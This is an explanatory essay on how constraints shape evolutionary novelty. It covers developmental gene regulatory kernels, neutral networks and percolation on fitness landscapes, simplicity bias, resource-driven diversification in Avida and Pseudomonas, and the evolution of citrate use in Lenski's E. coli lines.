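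The conserved gene *orthodenticle* helps to form the front of the head in a wide range of animals. When researchers reduce its activity in embryos, the embryos always die. When they reduce it at later stages, the head reorganises dramatically but still works. The same gene can be indispensable at one stage and open to change at another, so its long conservation does not mean that every use of it is fixed.

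### Kernels and body plans

Animal body plans have been very stable. *Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans* (Davidson and Erwin, 2006) states that almost all the arrangements that distinguish the animal phyla existed by the early Cambrian. Insects and four-limbed vertebrates, including dinosaurs, evolved later as variations within existing phyla.

Davidson and Erwin looked for an explanation in gene regulatory networks, the sets of genes that control one another during development. They proposed that each major body part depends on a *kernel*, a small group of regulatory genes that mark out the region of the embryo where the part will form. A kernel serves only that part, though its genes may have other uses. Switching on each gene in the kernel requires the products of several others, so if any gene fails, the whole kernel fails and the animal is likely to lack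 the part.

Their clearest example comes from the embryos of sea urchins and starfish. Five regulatory genes, *blimp1*, *otx*, *bra*, *foxa* and *gatae*, help to specify the future gut. The *otx* gene receives input from three of the five. The two lineages separated about half a billion years ago, yet Davidson and Erwin found the same connections in both, although the surrounding connections had changed. They also proposed that flies and vertebrates share a kernel for the heart.

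Other parts of the network are easier to change. Signalling systems such as Wnt and Hedgehog operate in many organs, and their connections vary even between related animals. Many Hox genes work as switches that permit or prevent a process in a particular region. The genes that make muscle proteins, skin or digestive enzymes are at the edge of the network and regulate nothing else, so changes to them do little damage elsewhere. However, in *Analysis of mammalian gene batteries reveals both stable ancestral cores and highly dynamic regulatory sequences*, Ettwiller, Budd and colleagues (2008) examined the sets of genes that 16 transcription factors control in mammals and found that although the regulatory DNA changed quickly, each set kept a stable core.

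On this account, once kernels existed, evolution could build on them but not take them apart, so later change had to happen elsewhere. Davidson and Erwin (2009) made a version of the middle claim when they wrote that kernels "canalize the possibilities of downstream evolutionary change".

In *Comment on "Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans"* (2006), the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne took Erwin and Davidson to be proposing that phyla arose through large mutations and a special evolutionary process, and he objected that natural selection explains their origin adequately. Erwin and Davidson replied in their *Response to Comment* (2006) that they had proposed no such leap and were describing how developmental constraints, once introduced, affect the later evolution of networks. Their original paper supports them on this point, since it says that kernels formed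 by the same processes as the rest of the network. But they also criticised biologists in it for assuming that evolution has always worked in the same way, so it is easy to see why Coyne read it as a challenge.

Rigid kernels can explain why old body parts persist, but not why new kernels for new parts stopped appearing. An animal could keep its gut kernel unchanged and still evolve a kernel for a different part. Palaeontologists have also considered another explanation, that early animals had more empty ecological niches to fill.

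Newer data make the gut kernel look less uniform. *From Genes to Gonads* (2026), a review of sea urchin reproduction, describes a loop of only three genes, *otx*, *brachyury* (*bra*) and *foxa*, as essentially unchanged across the classes of echinoderms, the phylum that includes starfish and sea urchins. Evidence from a sea anemone, whose lineage split off before animals with left and right sides evolved, also fits the smaller loop. *A Framework for the Establishment of a Cnidarian Gene Regulatory Network for "Endomesoderm" Specification* (2012) found that the anemone's versions of those three genes are active at the right time and place, while its versions of *blimp1* and *gatae* are not. The five-gene kernel may therefore have grown from an older core, although activity alone does not prove that the three genes regulate one another in the anemone.

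The comparison between sea urchins and starfish is also incomplete. *Systematic comparison of sea urchin and sea star developmental gene regulatory networks* (2020) maps 84 connections among 42 components in the starfish and 271 among 72 in the sea urchin. It calls the connections "largely provisional" until other methods confirm them. Some apparent differences may only reflect how much biologists have studied each animal.

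Sea urchins provide a natural test of whether a gene network that has stayed the same for a long time can still change. Their network for early development has been similar in several species for more than 50 million years, but in the lineage leading to *Heliocidaris erythrogramma*, the larva stopped feeding and early development changed extensively. *Comparative Developmental Transcriptomics Reveals Rewiring of a Highly Conserved Gene Regulatory Network during a Major Life History Switch* (2016) describes the network as rewired. *Single-Cell Transcriptomics Reveals Evolutionary Reconfiguration of Embryonic Cell Fate Specification in the Sea Urchin Heliocidaris erythrogramma* (2024) compared this species with one that kept the older way of developing. In the older form, the main signalling centre is in the same place as the first cells to take on a specific fate, but in *H. erythrogramma*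 the two are separate in space and time. Many individual connections seem to have survived, but they operate later.

This shows that tens of millions of years of stability are poor evidence that a network cannot change. A change may have brought no advantage until the larva's way of life was different. The finding does not refute the kernel theory, because the connection was delayed rather than lost.

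### The argument that a fixed toolkit makes variation workable

McInerney makes the strong claim that "the constraint is the medium of creativity." He argues that a change in a Hox gene can produce a complete wing in the wrong place only because the rest of the wing-making process is reliable. If that process were constantly changing, the same mutation would have unpredictable and usually lethal results. Animals therefore need a fixed toolkit to vary what they build with it. He makes the same argument about the genetic code, which limits nearly all proteins to the same twenty amino acids yet allows haemoglobin, spider silk and snake venom.

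He concedes that nobody has tested what would happen if every lineage reinvented its body-patterning genes, but he guesses that the result would be "absolutely nothing coherent".

The argument depends on treating reliable development within an organism and conservation across lineages as the same kind of stability. For a Hox mutation to yield a whole wing, the wing-making process has to be reliable in that fly at that time, but it does not have to match the process in a mouse or in an ancestor that lived 600 million years ago. A toolkit could change slowly and still be reliable in every generation, as long as each small change was compatible with the rest. Something like this does happen in the "developmental systems drift" that Moczek describes, where a structure stays recognisably the same while the mechanism that produces it diverges between lineages. This is a problem for the claim that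 deep conservation is necessary, but not for the more modest claim that development has to be dependable.

New genes do arise from DNA that previously encoded nothing, so McInerney also overstates his case when he writes that animal diversity came from reusing genes and "not at all by de novo gene invention". Peterson and Müller cite a study of several fruit fly species in which 11.9 per cent of the new genes had this origin. They also mention Arctic fish whose antifreeze proteins came partly from non-coding DNA. Evolution can therefore still add genes to the toolkit, although reuse may explain most changes in form, since a new gene need not produce a new body part.

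A harder objection is that conservation may show only that change is lethal. *Coherence, transformation, and breakdown in living systems* (2026), a hypothesis paper, explains the stability of kernels by "generative entrenchment", which means that a component is harder to alter when more of the body depends on it. Suppose that a mutation in a gene has a 10 per cent chance of disrupting each process that depends on it, independently of the others. The chance that it disrupts none of *n* processes is 0.9ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for a gene with one dependent process but about 1.5 per cent for a gene with 40. The second gene will change very little even if its conservation brings no creative benefit. In the terms used earlier, this is a selective constraint, because the mutations arise but the embryos with disrupted processes die.

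Both explanations could be true, since a process that is too important to change may also be dependable to build with. But both predict old, stable genes, so finding more of those genes cannot show which is right. It would help to compare lineages whose toolkits have changed at different rates and see whether those with more conserved toolkits produced more new forms.

Moczek is more careful about the cause. He too writes that diversity exists because of conservation, but he first asks why such a limited set of genes is not a major constraint. His answer is modularity, which lets animals use the same processes in new places, at new times and in new amounts, independently of one another. Gerhart and Kirschner similarly say that the core processes are themselves constrained but "deconstrain" regulatory change. On this reasoning, a fixed set of genes would be a hindrance if every part were tied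 to every other. The benefit comes from limiting how far a change in one part can spread, which is separate from keeping the parts the same.

### New regulatory links in bacteria

In 2008, a team tested on a large scale whether *E. coli* tolerates new connections among its existing genes. A bacterial gene has a promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls when the cell reads the gene. The team created new links in the network by joining promoters to regulatory genes that those promoters do not normally control. They made 598 combinations and added each one to bacteria that still had all their original genes and links.

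The bacteria tolerated about 95 per cent of the new networks, and very few of the additions altered growth. Some of the altered bacteria consistently outcompeted the original strain under selection. This tolerance supports the part of Gerhart and Kirschner's theory that says new regulation is often survivable, because far more of the networks should have failed if any unplanned link severely disrupted regulation.

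The *E. coli* experiment only partly tests McInerney's claim. Every strain kept the same conserved genes, so there was no comparison group with a less conserved toolkit. The original network also remained in place and could have compensated for a disruptive addition. Tolerance of a new link does not show that the link produces novelty, because selection cannot act on a link that has no effect. Finally, *E. coli* is a single cell with no body plan, so a misplaced signal cannot cause errors such as a leg growing on the head.

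More recent experiments with the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* did require the network to do something new. In *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, Shepherd, Pierce and Taylor (2023) studied bacteria that had lost a function and could regain it if another transcription factor took over. The same factor repeatedly took over first, and others did so only after the researchers had eliminated that route. The existing network therefore influenced which solution evolved, much as the middle claim predicts.

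Taylor and Rice (2026), in *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks in Bacteria*, trace these innovations to crosstalk, the tendency of a transcription factor to bind to DNA sites other than its usual targets. A factor that already binds weakly to the right genes can take on a new role just by becoming more active or more abundant. The old network gave the bacteria something to build on, and they could adapt partly because its regulators were not perfectly specific.

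## Connected paths through mostly unworkable designs

The *Pseudomonas* bacteria needed only a small change to regain their lost function, but it isn't obvious that a small change should often be enough. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. A chain of only 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, most of which probably do nothing useful. In 1969 the biologist Frank Salisbury argued that a useful protein therefore had almost no chance of arising by mutation, which would leave natural selection with nothing to select.

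### Maynard Smith's word game

Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied with a word game in which the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate must be a real word. For example, WORD becomes GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. The letters stand for amino acids and the real words for proteins that work. Every intermediate must be a real word because selection would usually eliminate a useless protein before a second mutation could make it work.

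On this view, useful proteins can be extremely rare as long as each one has useful neighbours. If a protein has N neighbours (sequences one mutation away), and a fraction f of them work at least as well in some environment, working proteins form a network if fN is greater than 1. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single substitutions, and the genetic code allows roughly 1,000 of them in one step, so f has to be more than about one in a thousand. The share of *all* sequences that work can be far lower, because a sequence is much more likely to work if it differs from a working protein in only one place.

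Most four-letter strings are not English words, yet most four-letter words can be reached from one another by changing one letter at a time, with a word at every step. Smerlak (2021), in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, found that 2,268 of about 2,400 four-letter words belong to one such connected set. There are 456,976 strings of four letters, and each has 100 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. If the words were scattered at random among the strings, they would average only about half a neighbouring word each, and the network would break into small groups. Real words are connected because they share spelling patterns, which makes them cluster.

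Clumping does not always connect most words into one set. Maynard Smith thought that eight-letter words formed small islands in a sea of nonsense, and Smerlak's count shows that seven-letter words are already fragmented, with only 2,081 of 10,926 in the largest connected set.

### Neutral networks and robustness

Biologists have studied connected sets most thoroughly in RNA, a chain built from four kinds of base (A, C, G and U) that folds back on itself where its bases pair up. G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G also pairs more weakly with U. A G–C pair can therefore become an A–U pair in two mutations, through G–U, and the bases stay paired at each step. Many of the unpaired bases can also change freely.

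As a result, a huge number of sequences can fold into the same shape, meaning the same pattern of pairs. An RNA of 30 bases has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences but only about 3 million possible shapes (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022, *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*). That is an average of nearly 400 billion sequences per shape. Sequences that have the same shape or function and are linked by single mutations form a neutral network. Smerlak computed a network of 17,557 sequences for one shape of an 18-base RNA, leaving out some kinds of pair.

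The biologist Andreas Wagner used these networks to explain how robustness, the ability to keep the same form despite mutations, can be compatible with novelty. He argued that a robust population can drift along its neutral network and reach places with different neighbours. This addresses an apparent paradox, since a robust organism would seem to offer selection less if most mutations change nothing.

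An RNA of 30 bases has 90 neighbours. If the sequence is completely fragile, all 90 might have new shapes, but it cannot change without losing its function. A sequence with 30 neutral neighbours has at most 60 new shapes around it, but each neutral step can bring it next to others. After visiting ten such sequences, a population could have encountered up to 600 new shapes while keeping its own.

Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, describe two experiments relevant to this argument. In one, researchers let bacteria accumulate mutations in the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, under conditions where the mutations did not affect its function, and then selected for green. These populations evolved the new colour faster, performed better and reached a wider variety of solutions than populations without the accumulated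 mutations. This shows that neutral variation can help later adaptation. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because the populations with accumulated mutations started with more variation.

The other experiment comes closer to testing robustness itself. Fluorescent proteins that had evolved under strong selection for yellow folded better and tolerated mutations better, which let them evolve a new colour faster. This gives some support to the strong claim, because a stricter requirement led to faster innovation later. But the requirement was for good performance, and good folding helps with almost any function. Another kind of limit might not have this side benefit.

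Smerlak disputes the idea that populations drift freely. In a large population with many mutations, sequences with few working neighbours lose more offspring to harmful mutations than sequences in well-connected regions do, so the population gathers in the best-connected part of the network. Among the four-letter words, 90 per cent of the population ends up in a core of 420 words.

Smerlak simulated this with 1,000 individuals and a mutation in a tenth of them each generation. The population almost always got from WORD to GENE, but it rarely got from OPUS to ARTS, which lie on a narrow ridge of words. It succeeded only in the first few generations, before the core had trapped it. A population of 100 was more likely to reach ARTS than a population of 1,000.

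In this model, a connected path is necessary but may not be enough. The effect is strongest where many new mutants appear in every generation, as in RNA viruses. In a small population with rare mutations, one neutral variant usually replaces another before the next appears, so Wagner's free drift is a reasonable approximation.

### The percolation threshold

In the 1990s, the theorist Sergey Gavrilets and the mathematician Janko Gravner worked out how rare workable genotypes can be before the network connecting them breaks up. Gavrilets called this a "holey" landscape, where the holes are genotypes that don't work. He wanted to explain how one species becomes two. *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes* describes how populations diverge along the network until a hole lies between them, without either having to cross it.

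Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets restate the basic result in *Percolation on fitness landscapes*. Suppose a genotype has L sites, each with two versions, 0 and 1. There are then 2ᴸ genotypes, each with L neighbours. Suppose also that each genotype works with probability p, independently of the others.

Now explore outward from one workable genotype. On average, pL of its neighbours work. Each of those has L − 1 neighbours besides the one already visited, and again about pL of them work. If pL is less than 1, the exploration soon dies out. If pL is greater than 1, each step tends to open up more than one further step, and the exploration can continue indefinitely. A giant connected set therefore appears when

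p > 1/L.

This is Maynard Smith's condition again, with p for f and L for N.

The size of the giant set depends on λ = pL, the average number of workable neighbours. The chance δ that an exploration dies out satisfies δ = e^(λ(δ − 1)), and the giant set contains the remaining share of workable genotypes, 1 − δ. When λ = 2, this share is about 80 per cent. If L is 1,000, then p is 0.002, so 99.8 per cent of genotypes can be forbidden at random and about 80 per cent of the rest still form one connected set. Most of the other workable genotypes have no workable neighbours. At λ = 1.1 the giant set contains only about 18 per cent of the workable genotypes, and just below λ = 1 there is no giant set.

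Workable long genotypes can form connected paths because each one can change in so many ways. On a two-dimensional map, a few holes in a row can block a road, but a genotype with 1,000 sites can change in 1,000 directions. Gravner and colleagues found that the share of designs that must work for such paths to form is even lower, roughly 1/2ⁿ, for organisms described by n continuous traits, with small workable regions scattered at random. With 20 traits, that is about one in a million.

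The result is good evidence for the weak claim that constraint leaves room for novelty. It cannot support the strong claim that constraint creates new routes to novelty, because forbidding a genotype never opens a path in this model. The result only shows how many genotypes can be forbidden while the rest of the network stays connected.

It also depends on the assumption that the workable genotypes are scattered at random. Real ones clump, and Gravner and colleagues studied what happens when neighbouring genotypes often share a phenotype and so work or fail together. A little clumping helps. If each genotype shares its phenotype with half a neighbour on average, the workable share needed for a giant set falls by half. But if it shares its phenotype with two neighbours, the required share rises to nearly three times the original. By then a single phenotype covers most of the genotypes, and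 if that phenotype fails, as it probably will, only scraps are left to connect. (They derived these figures by an informal argument and checked them with simulations of up to 20 sites.)

### Scattered and structured prohibitions

A few well-placed prohibitions can cut workable designs off from one another, which a vast number of scattered prohibitions cannot do. For example, four sites, each either 0 or 1, give 16 designs. If the six designs with exactly two 1s are forbidden, no series of single mutations can get from a design with fewer than two 1s to one with more than two, because each mutation changes the number of 1s by exactly one. The ten remaining designs therefore fall into two separate sets of five.

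With 1,000 sites, the same kind of rule forbids every design with exactly 500 1s. This removes only 2.5 per cent of designs but splits the rest into two equal halves with no path between them. By contrast, banning 99.8 per cent of designs at random leaves most of the remaining ones connected to each other.

Counting 1s is artificial, but parts that have to match create the same kind of barrier. Suppose that site 1 determines the shape of a signalling molecule and site 2 the shape of its receptor. The molecule and receptor work if both are old or both are new, but a mixture fails. This splits the workable designs into two halves with no path between them, whatever happens at the other 998 sites. Maynard Smith described the same situation in proteins, where two mutations are useful only together.

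Gravner and colleagues analysed prohibitions on pairs of this kind. An example with three sites, each either 0 or 1, shows how they interact. The first three rules forbid 0 at both of the first two sites, 1 at both of them, and 1 at site 2 together with 0 at site 3. Three of the eight designs are left, 011, 100 and 101, and no change at a single site turns 011 into either of the others. Two more rules forbid 0 at site 1 with 1 at site 3, and 1 at site 1 with 0 at site 2. Together the five rules exclude every design, although each on its own would allow three quarters of them.

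The same thing happens on a large scale. With 1,000 sites, there are about 2 million possible pair prohibitions, but once more than about 1,000 are chosen at random, almost certainly no design is workable. The prohibitions form chains in which one choice forces another until some site has to be both 0 and 1. If each prohibition instead removed a quarter of the remaining designs, 1,000 of them would still leave about 10¹⁷⁶ designs.

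Below that number, random pair prohibitions do surprisingly little to disconnect the workable designs. Gravner and colleagues' formula for very long genotypes implies that 500 random prohibitions on 1,000 sites leave the workable designs in a single connected set about nine times in ten, even though fewer than one design in 10³¹ survives. By contrast, the two prohibitions on the signal and its receptor leave half of all designs but always split them.

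The share of designs that a set of prohibitions removes is a poor guide to whether the remaining designs connect. This matters for biology because physical and developmental limits rarely remove designs at random. They tend to rule out combinations of traits, such as a thick body with no way to transport oxygen. Researchers can't tell from the percolation threshold, which assumes random removal, whether such limits leave a connected path, so they have to measure it.

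### Measured landscapes

*Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich et al., 2006) examines five mutations in an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Together, they raise resistance to one antibiotic about 100,000-fold. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but when the researchers examined the 32 possible combinations, they found that resistance increased at every step in only 18 of those orders. Some mutations are useful only after another has occurred, so many orders include a step that selection would not favour.

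This requirement is stricter than the one in the word game. *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) explains that a path through a holey landscape only has to avoid the holes, whereas a path up an ordinary fitness landscape (a map from each genotype to its fitness) has to keep rising. The enzyme supports the middle claim, that constraint directs which novelty appears, since selection can reach the same end point by only a few of the conceivable routes. But the count of 18 out of 120 includes only direct routes, on which each of the five mutations happens once and is never reversed. It leaves out detours through a sixth mutation, which a population might also take.

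A much larger study, described by Li and colleagues, suggests that detours are common. It measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions of dihydrofolate reductase, another resistance enzyme, in *E. coli*. The landscape was rugged, with many local peaks where any single mutation lowers fitness. Many paths still led uphill to the highest peak without crossing a deep valley, whereas in a landscape with few dimensions a population would probably get stuck on a local peak. Li and colleagues report similar results for stretches of DNA that regulate genes, and they suggest that ruggedness may make evolution less predictable rather than trap it, because different populations climb different peaks.

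These results are encouraging, but they cover a very small part of the possible sequences. Four bases at nine positions already give 262,144 sequences, and a typical gene has hundreds of positions. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* notes that biologists have few tools for tracing possible paths between distantly related proteins, so they know much less about whether workable paths connect very different sequences.

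Laboratory maps can also overstate or understate which paths are open. Li and colleagues point out that these maps often measure growth, or a molecular proxy for fitness, in a simplified system. A version of a molecule that works there may fail in a whole organism. The landscape also changes with conditions such as temperature or drug dose, so a path that is closed in one environment may be open in another. These maps cover only single molecules. For the gene networks that control development, Li and colleagues say the limited evidence so far suggests a much more constrained landscape.

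### The bias toward simple and symmetric forms

Even if a path exists, evolution may never take it, because mutation produces some forms far more often than others. Johnston and colleagues found an extreme case in a computer model of protein complexes, which are clusters of proteins that stick together. In the model, the genome specifies a set of square tiles with labelled edges, and the tiles join wherever their labels match. Populations of 100 genomes evolved under selection for shapes made of exactly 16 tiles. All 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit.

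The 17 most symmetric shapes made up about 30 per cent of the outcomes, more than 200,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Selection could not have caused this, because it did not favour any possible shape over another.

Random mutation produces symmetric shapes more often because they need fewer instructions. An irregular shape may need a different tile for every position, while a symmetric one can use the same tile repeatedly. The parts of the genome that a shape doesn't need can take any value. Suppose a genome has 100 binary digits, and one shape needs 20 of them to be right while another needs 40. Then 2⁸⁰ genomes produce the first shape and 2⁶⁰ produce the second, so random mutation will find the first about a million times as often.

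Johnston and colleagues compare development to a computer that runs whatever a monkey types. A monkey without the computer needs 1,000 correct keystrokes to produce "01" 500 times. If the computer runs what it types, a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times gives the same result, and the monkey is vastly more likely to type that instruction by accident.

The length of the shortest program that produces an output is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute it exactly in general, so researchers use an approximation, K, such as how far a file describing the output can be compressed. For a wide class of genotype–phenotype maps, the probability P that a random genotype gives a particular phenotype then has an upper bound:

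P ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on the phenotype. For the tiles, K is the number of kinds of edge that take part in building the shape, and Johnston and colleagues illustrate the bound with a = 0.75 and b = 0. A shape with K = 4 can then make up at most an eighth of random genotypes. With K = 20 the limit is about one in 33,000, and with K = 40 it is about one in a billion. A simple shape may still be rare, because the formula sets only a maximum, but a complex shape cannot be common.

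This puts many forms out of practical reach without forbidding any of them. If a shape turns up once in a billion mutants and a population produces 1,000 new mutants per generation, the shape will appear about once in a million generations. For a shape with K = 80, the bound allows at most one in 10¹⁸ mutants, so the same population would wait at least 10¹⁵ generations on average, however useful the shape might be.

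Natural RNA seems to show the same bias. Johnston and colleagues compared how often different shapes occur among natural 30-base RNAs in a database and among random sequences, and the frequencies correlated at 0.71. For 100-base RNAs, with the shapes grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92. These correlations are better evidence than the small share of possible shapes found in the database. It contained only 17,603 of the roughly 3 million possible 30-base shapes, but it had just 40,554 sequences of this length, so it could not have contained more than about 1 per cent of the shapes. The correlations support the middle claim more directly than most evidence from whole bodies does, because the researchers could calculate what random mutation would produce and compare it with what evolved.

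Real protein complexes also tend to be symmetric, though selection is harder to rule out here. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that simple forms can also arise because many of the problems organisms face come from simple physical laws, and the best solutions to simple problems are often simple. If so, symmetric complexes could be both the easiest to produce and the best, and their frequency would not show which of these made them common.

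It is also unclear how far the bias extends to bodies. Johnston and colleagues cite models of tooth development in which mutations produce simpler teeth more often than more complex ones. They expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes and already vary in the population, such as size. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found a simplicity bias in Dawkins's branching figures but says that clear evidence from real embryos will be harder to get, because researchers cannot map genotypes to bodies on anything like the same scale.

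The bound describes genotypes picked at random from the whole space, but a lineage explores genotypes close to its own. Li and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers reconstructed ancient proteins that switch genes on and tested large sets of variants against different DNA targets. Some targets were much easier to reach than others, and the easy ones included those that the proteins' descendants later recognised. The targets within reach also differed greatly between starting proteins. A form that is extremely rare among random genotypes may therefore be a few mutations away from a lineage that has already evolved something like it.

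## Scarce resources and competition

A new form that is only a few mutations away still has to spread, and whether it can often depends on what the rest of the population lives on. If everyone competes for one food and it runs short, a rare individual that can use a different food has little competition for it. Its descendants multiply until they compete heavily with each other for the new food, and then they lose their advantage. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. It can keep several types alive, whereas selection for a single best form tends to eliminate all the others. In an adaptive radiation, a lineage rapidly splits into types with different ways of life.

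### The advantage of being rare

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much scarcity this takes. A population of 1,000 organisms lives on food A. A mutation lets its owner eat food B instead, at a cost of 0.1 units of food a day. The environment supplies F units of each food per day, and no organism can eat more than 1 unit. (Everyone also has a basic source of energy that never runs out, which keeps the population at 1,000.)

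If F is 500, each A-eater gets 0.5 units. The first B-eater gets a full unit, or 0.9 after the cost, so its descendants spread. As they do, fewer organisms share food A, and the two types balance at about 556 A-eaters and 444 B-eaters, each with 0.9 units. If F is 5,000, every A-eater is already full, so a B-eater gets no extra food to offset the cost, and it disappears. If F is 0.05, food B provides less than its cost. B-eaters can spread if F is between about 0.1 and 900.

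### Self-copying programs

*Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (Chow, Wilke and colleagues, 2004) reports a similar pattern in Avida, a software world in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program is a list of 100 instructions. A program that performs one of nine logic functions gets extra energy, which lets it copy itself faster.

Each function used up its own resource. The resources flowed in at a constant rate and drained away in proportion to how much was there, so the more programs performed a function, the less each of them gained from it. The researchers varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude and did 25 runs at each level. They kept everything else the same, including the population of 3,000 programs and the mutation rate, which averaged one mutation for every two copies. Every run started from a program that could copy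 itself but could not perform any of the functions. They then counted species, defined as clusters of closely related programs.

The number of species was highest at intermediate resource inflow. When resources were very scarce, performing a function used more energy than it returned, and the programs that took over lived on their basic energy alone. When resources were very plentiful, the simplest functions could support the whole population, and the program that copied itself fastest took over. At intermediate inflow, programs that used a neglected resource had an advantage while they were rare. One community had six species, each the largest consumer of at least one resource. One species used a single resource and another used five. When the researchers turned mutation off and reintroduced species in small numbers, those species grew back to a stable level.

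This is close to the comparison needed to test the strong claim. The runs with plentiful resources were the less constrained alternative, with the same population, mutation rate and time, and they produced fewer species and fewer of the demanding functions. But the researchers had chosen the nine rewarded functions in advance. Moderate scarcity spread the population across ways of living that already existed in the system, and the number of species levelled off, with no run ending with more than six.

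The best level of supply probably differs between systems. In some experiments with bacteria, diversity kept rising as resource supply increased. Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey (2004), in *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation*, attribute differences in the size of radiations to the combined effect of energy supply and environmental disturbance, so supply alone may not predict where diversity peaks.

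### Still and shaken flasks

Chow and colleagues set up Avida as a well-stirred tank, with nine resources but no separate places. In a flask of bacteria, different places can have the same effect as different foods. In *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment* (1998), Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, each from a single cell, in 6 millilitres of broth. They left one set of flasks still and shook the other. Every day they took three flasks from each set, spread the bacteria on plates, and classified at least 100 colonies per flask by appearance.

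After three days, the still flasks contained many new types and remained diverse for the rest of the ten-day experiment. Most of the bacteria belonged to three types: the smooth ancestor, which lived in the broth; the "wrinkly spreader", which formed a mat on the surface; and the "fuzzy spreader". The shaken flasks contained only the smooth type.

The broth was rich in nutrients but ran short of oxygen. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* explains that the first bacteria to grow in a still flask create an oxygen gradient. The broth below the surface becomes poor in oxygen, which gives an advantage to cells that can stay at the top. Wrinkly spreaders stick to each other and to the glass, so they can form a mat where they have both oxygen and food. If there are too many of them, the mat becomes too heavy and sinks.

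Rainey and Travisano tested the advantage of rarity by mixing pairs of types at about 100 to 1 and growing them together for seven days. The rare type increased in five of the six combinations, but rare fuzzy spreaders could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. Rainey and Travisano first thought that fuzzy spreaders lived at the bottom of the flask. According to *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, later work found that these bacteria form surface rafts that collapse and re-form.

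In another test, the researchers let ten populations diversify in still flasks for a week and used each to start two new populations, one still and one shaken. Over the next two weeks, the still populations stayed diverse and the shaken ones lost most of their diversity. When they stopped shaking some of these, the diversity came back. The different types therefore needed still conditions to persist as well as to arise.

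Shaking a flask mixes in air, so it removes both the shortage of oxygen and the separate places to live. The experiment can't show which change mattered more. Van Houte, Padfield and colleagues (2020), in *Compost spatial heterogeneity promotes evolutionary diversification of a bacterium*, found a similar contrast in a more natural setting. In undisturbed potting compost, the same species evolved more specialists on particular resources, while generalists dominated in compost mixed with water. Their competition experiments suggested that the cause was patchy resources rather than other effects of mixing.

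Diversity arose in a well-stirred Avida tank, so it does not always require physical structure. Both experiments had several ways to survive and reproduce, and each became less rewarding as more individuals adopted it. Shaking a flask removes its physical structure, and if the flask holds only one kind of broth, the bacteria have little else to specialise in.

### Growth on citrate

The wrinkly spreader evolved within days, but a population can also leave an alternative food unused for a very long time. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli*, which researchers have transferred to fresh medium every day since. As Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) describe in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, the medium contains a limited amount of glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which the bacteria could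 not use for growth when oxygen was present. The extra citrate is left over from a 1950 recipe that included it for a different purpose.

After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one population contained bacteria that could grow on citrate. Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* repeats the team's estimate that each population had undergone billions of mutations by then. None of the other eleven had evolved this ability even after 30 years.

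*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes how *E. coli* evolved to use citrate in the presence of oxygen. The bacteria already had a gene for a citrate transporter, *citT*, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put one copy of *citT* next to a promoter that is active in oxygen. The transporter can bring in citrate only by exporting succinate or a similar molecule, so these bacteria could use only a little of the citrate each day. A later mutation activated another gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings succinate back into the cell to be exchanged again. By generation 33,000, the bacteria could use all the citrate, and the population had grown several-fold.

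To find out what had delayed the first step, Leon and colleagues inserted an active copy of *citT* into bacteria from different stages of the experiment. The copy gave the original ancestor an advantage of about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference they could measure. In the lineage that eventually used citrate, the duplication gave an advantage of 2.2 per cent. But the active gene harmed 11 of the 23 other strains they tested, and five of those lost more than 20 per cent of their fitness. Two of the worst affected took much longer to start growing after a transfer.

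At least one earlier mutation had removed this problem. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* traces that mutation to *gltA*, the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase. The duplication of *citT* hardly affected growth in bacteria with the mutated *gltA*, but it caused a long delay in growth when the researchers restored the original version. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* connects this preparation for using citrate to cross-feeding, in which some bacteria live partly on another's waste. Bacteria in this population had adapted to use acetate that others released, and the change in their metabolism appears to have made access to citrate slightly beneficial. Adapting to acetate may therefore have made it possible to use citrate.

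Competition for glucose also delayed the evolution of citrate use. A mutant with an advantage s gains on the rest of the population by a factor of about eˢ per generation, so a single cell's descendants need roughly ln(N)/s generations to match a population of N. In a population of 10 million, that is about 1,600 generations for an advantage of 1 per cent and 160 for an advantage of 10 per cent. While mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were still common, cells with such a mutation could easily overtake weak citrate users before the citrate users acquired the *dctA* mutation. Leon and colleagues concluded that citrate use could become established only after adaptation to glucose had slowed. They found no sign that the first citrate users had benefited from being rare in a diverse population.

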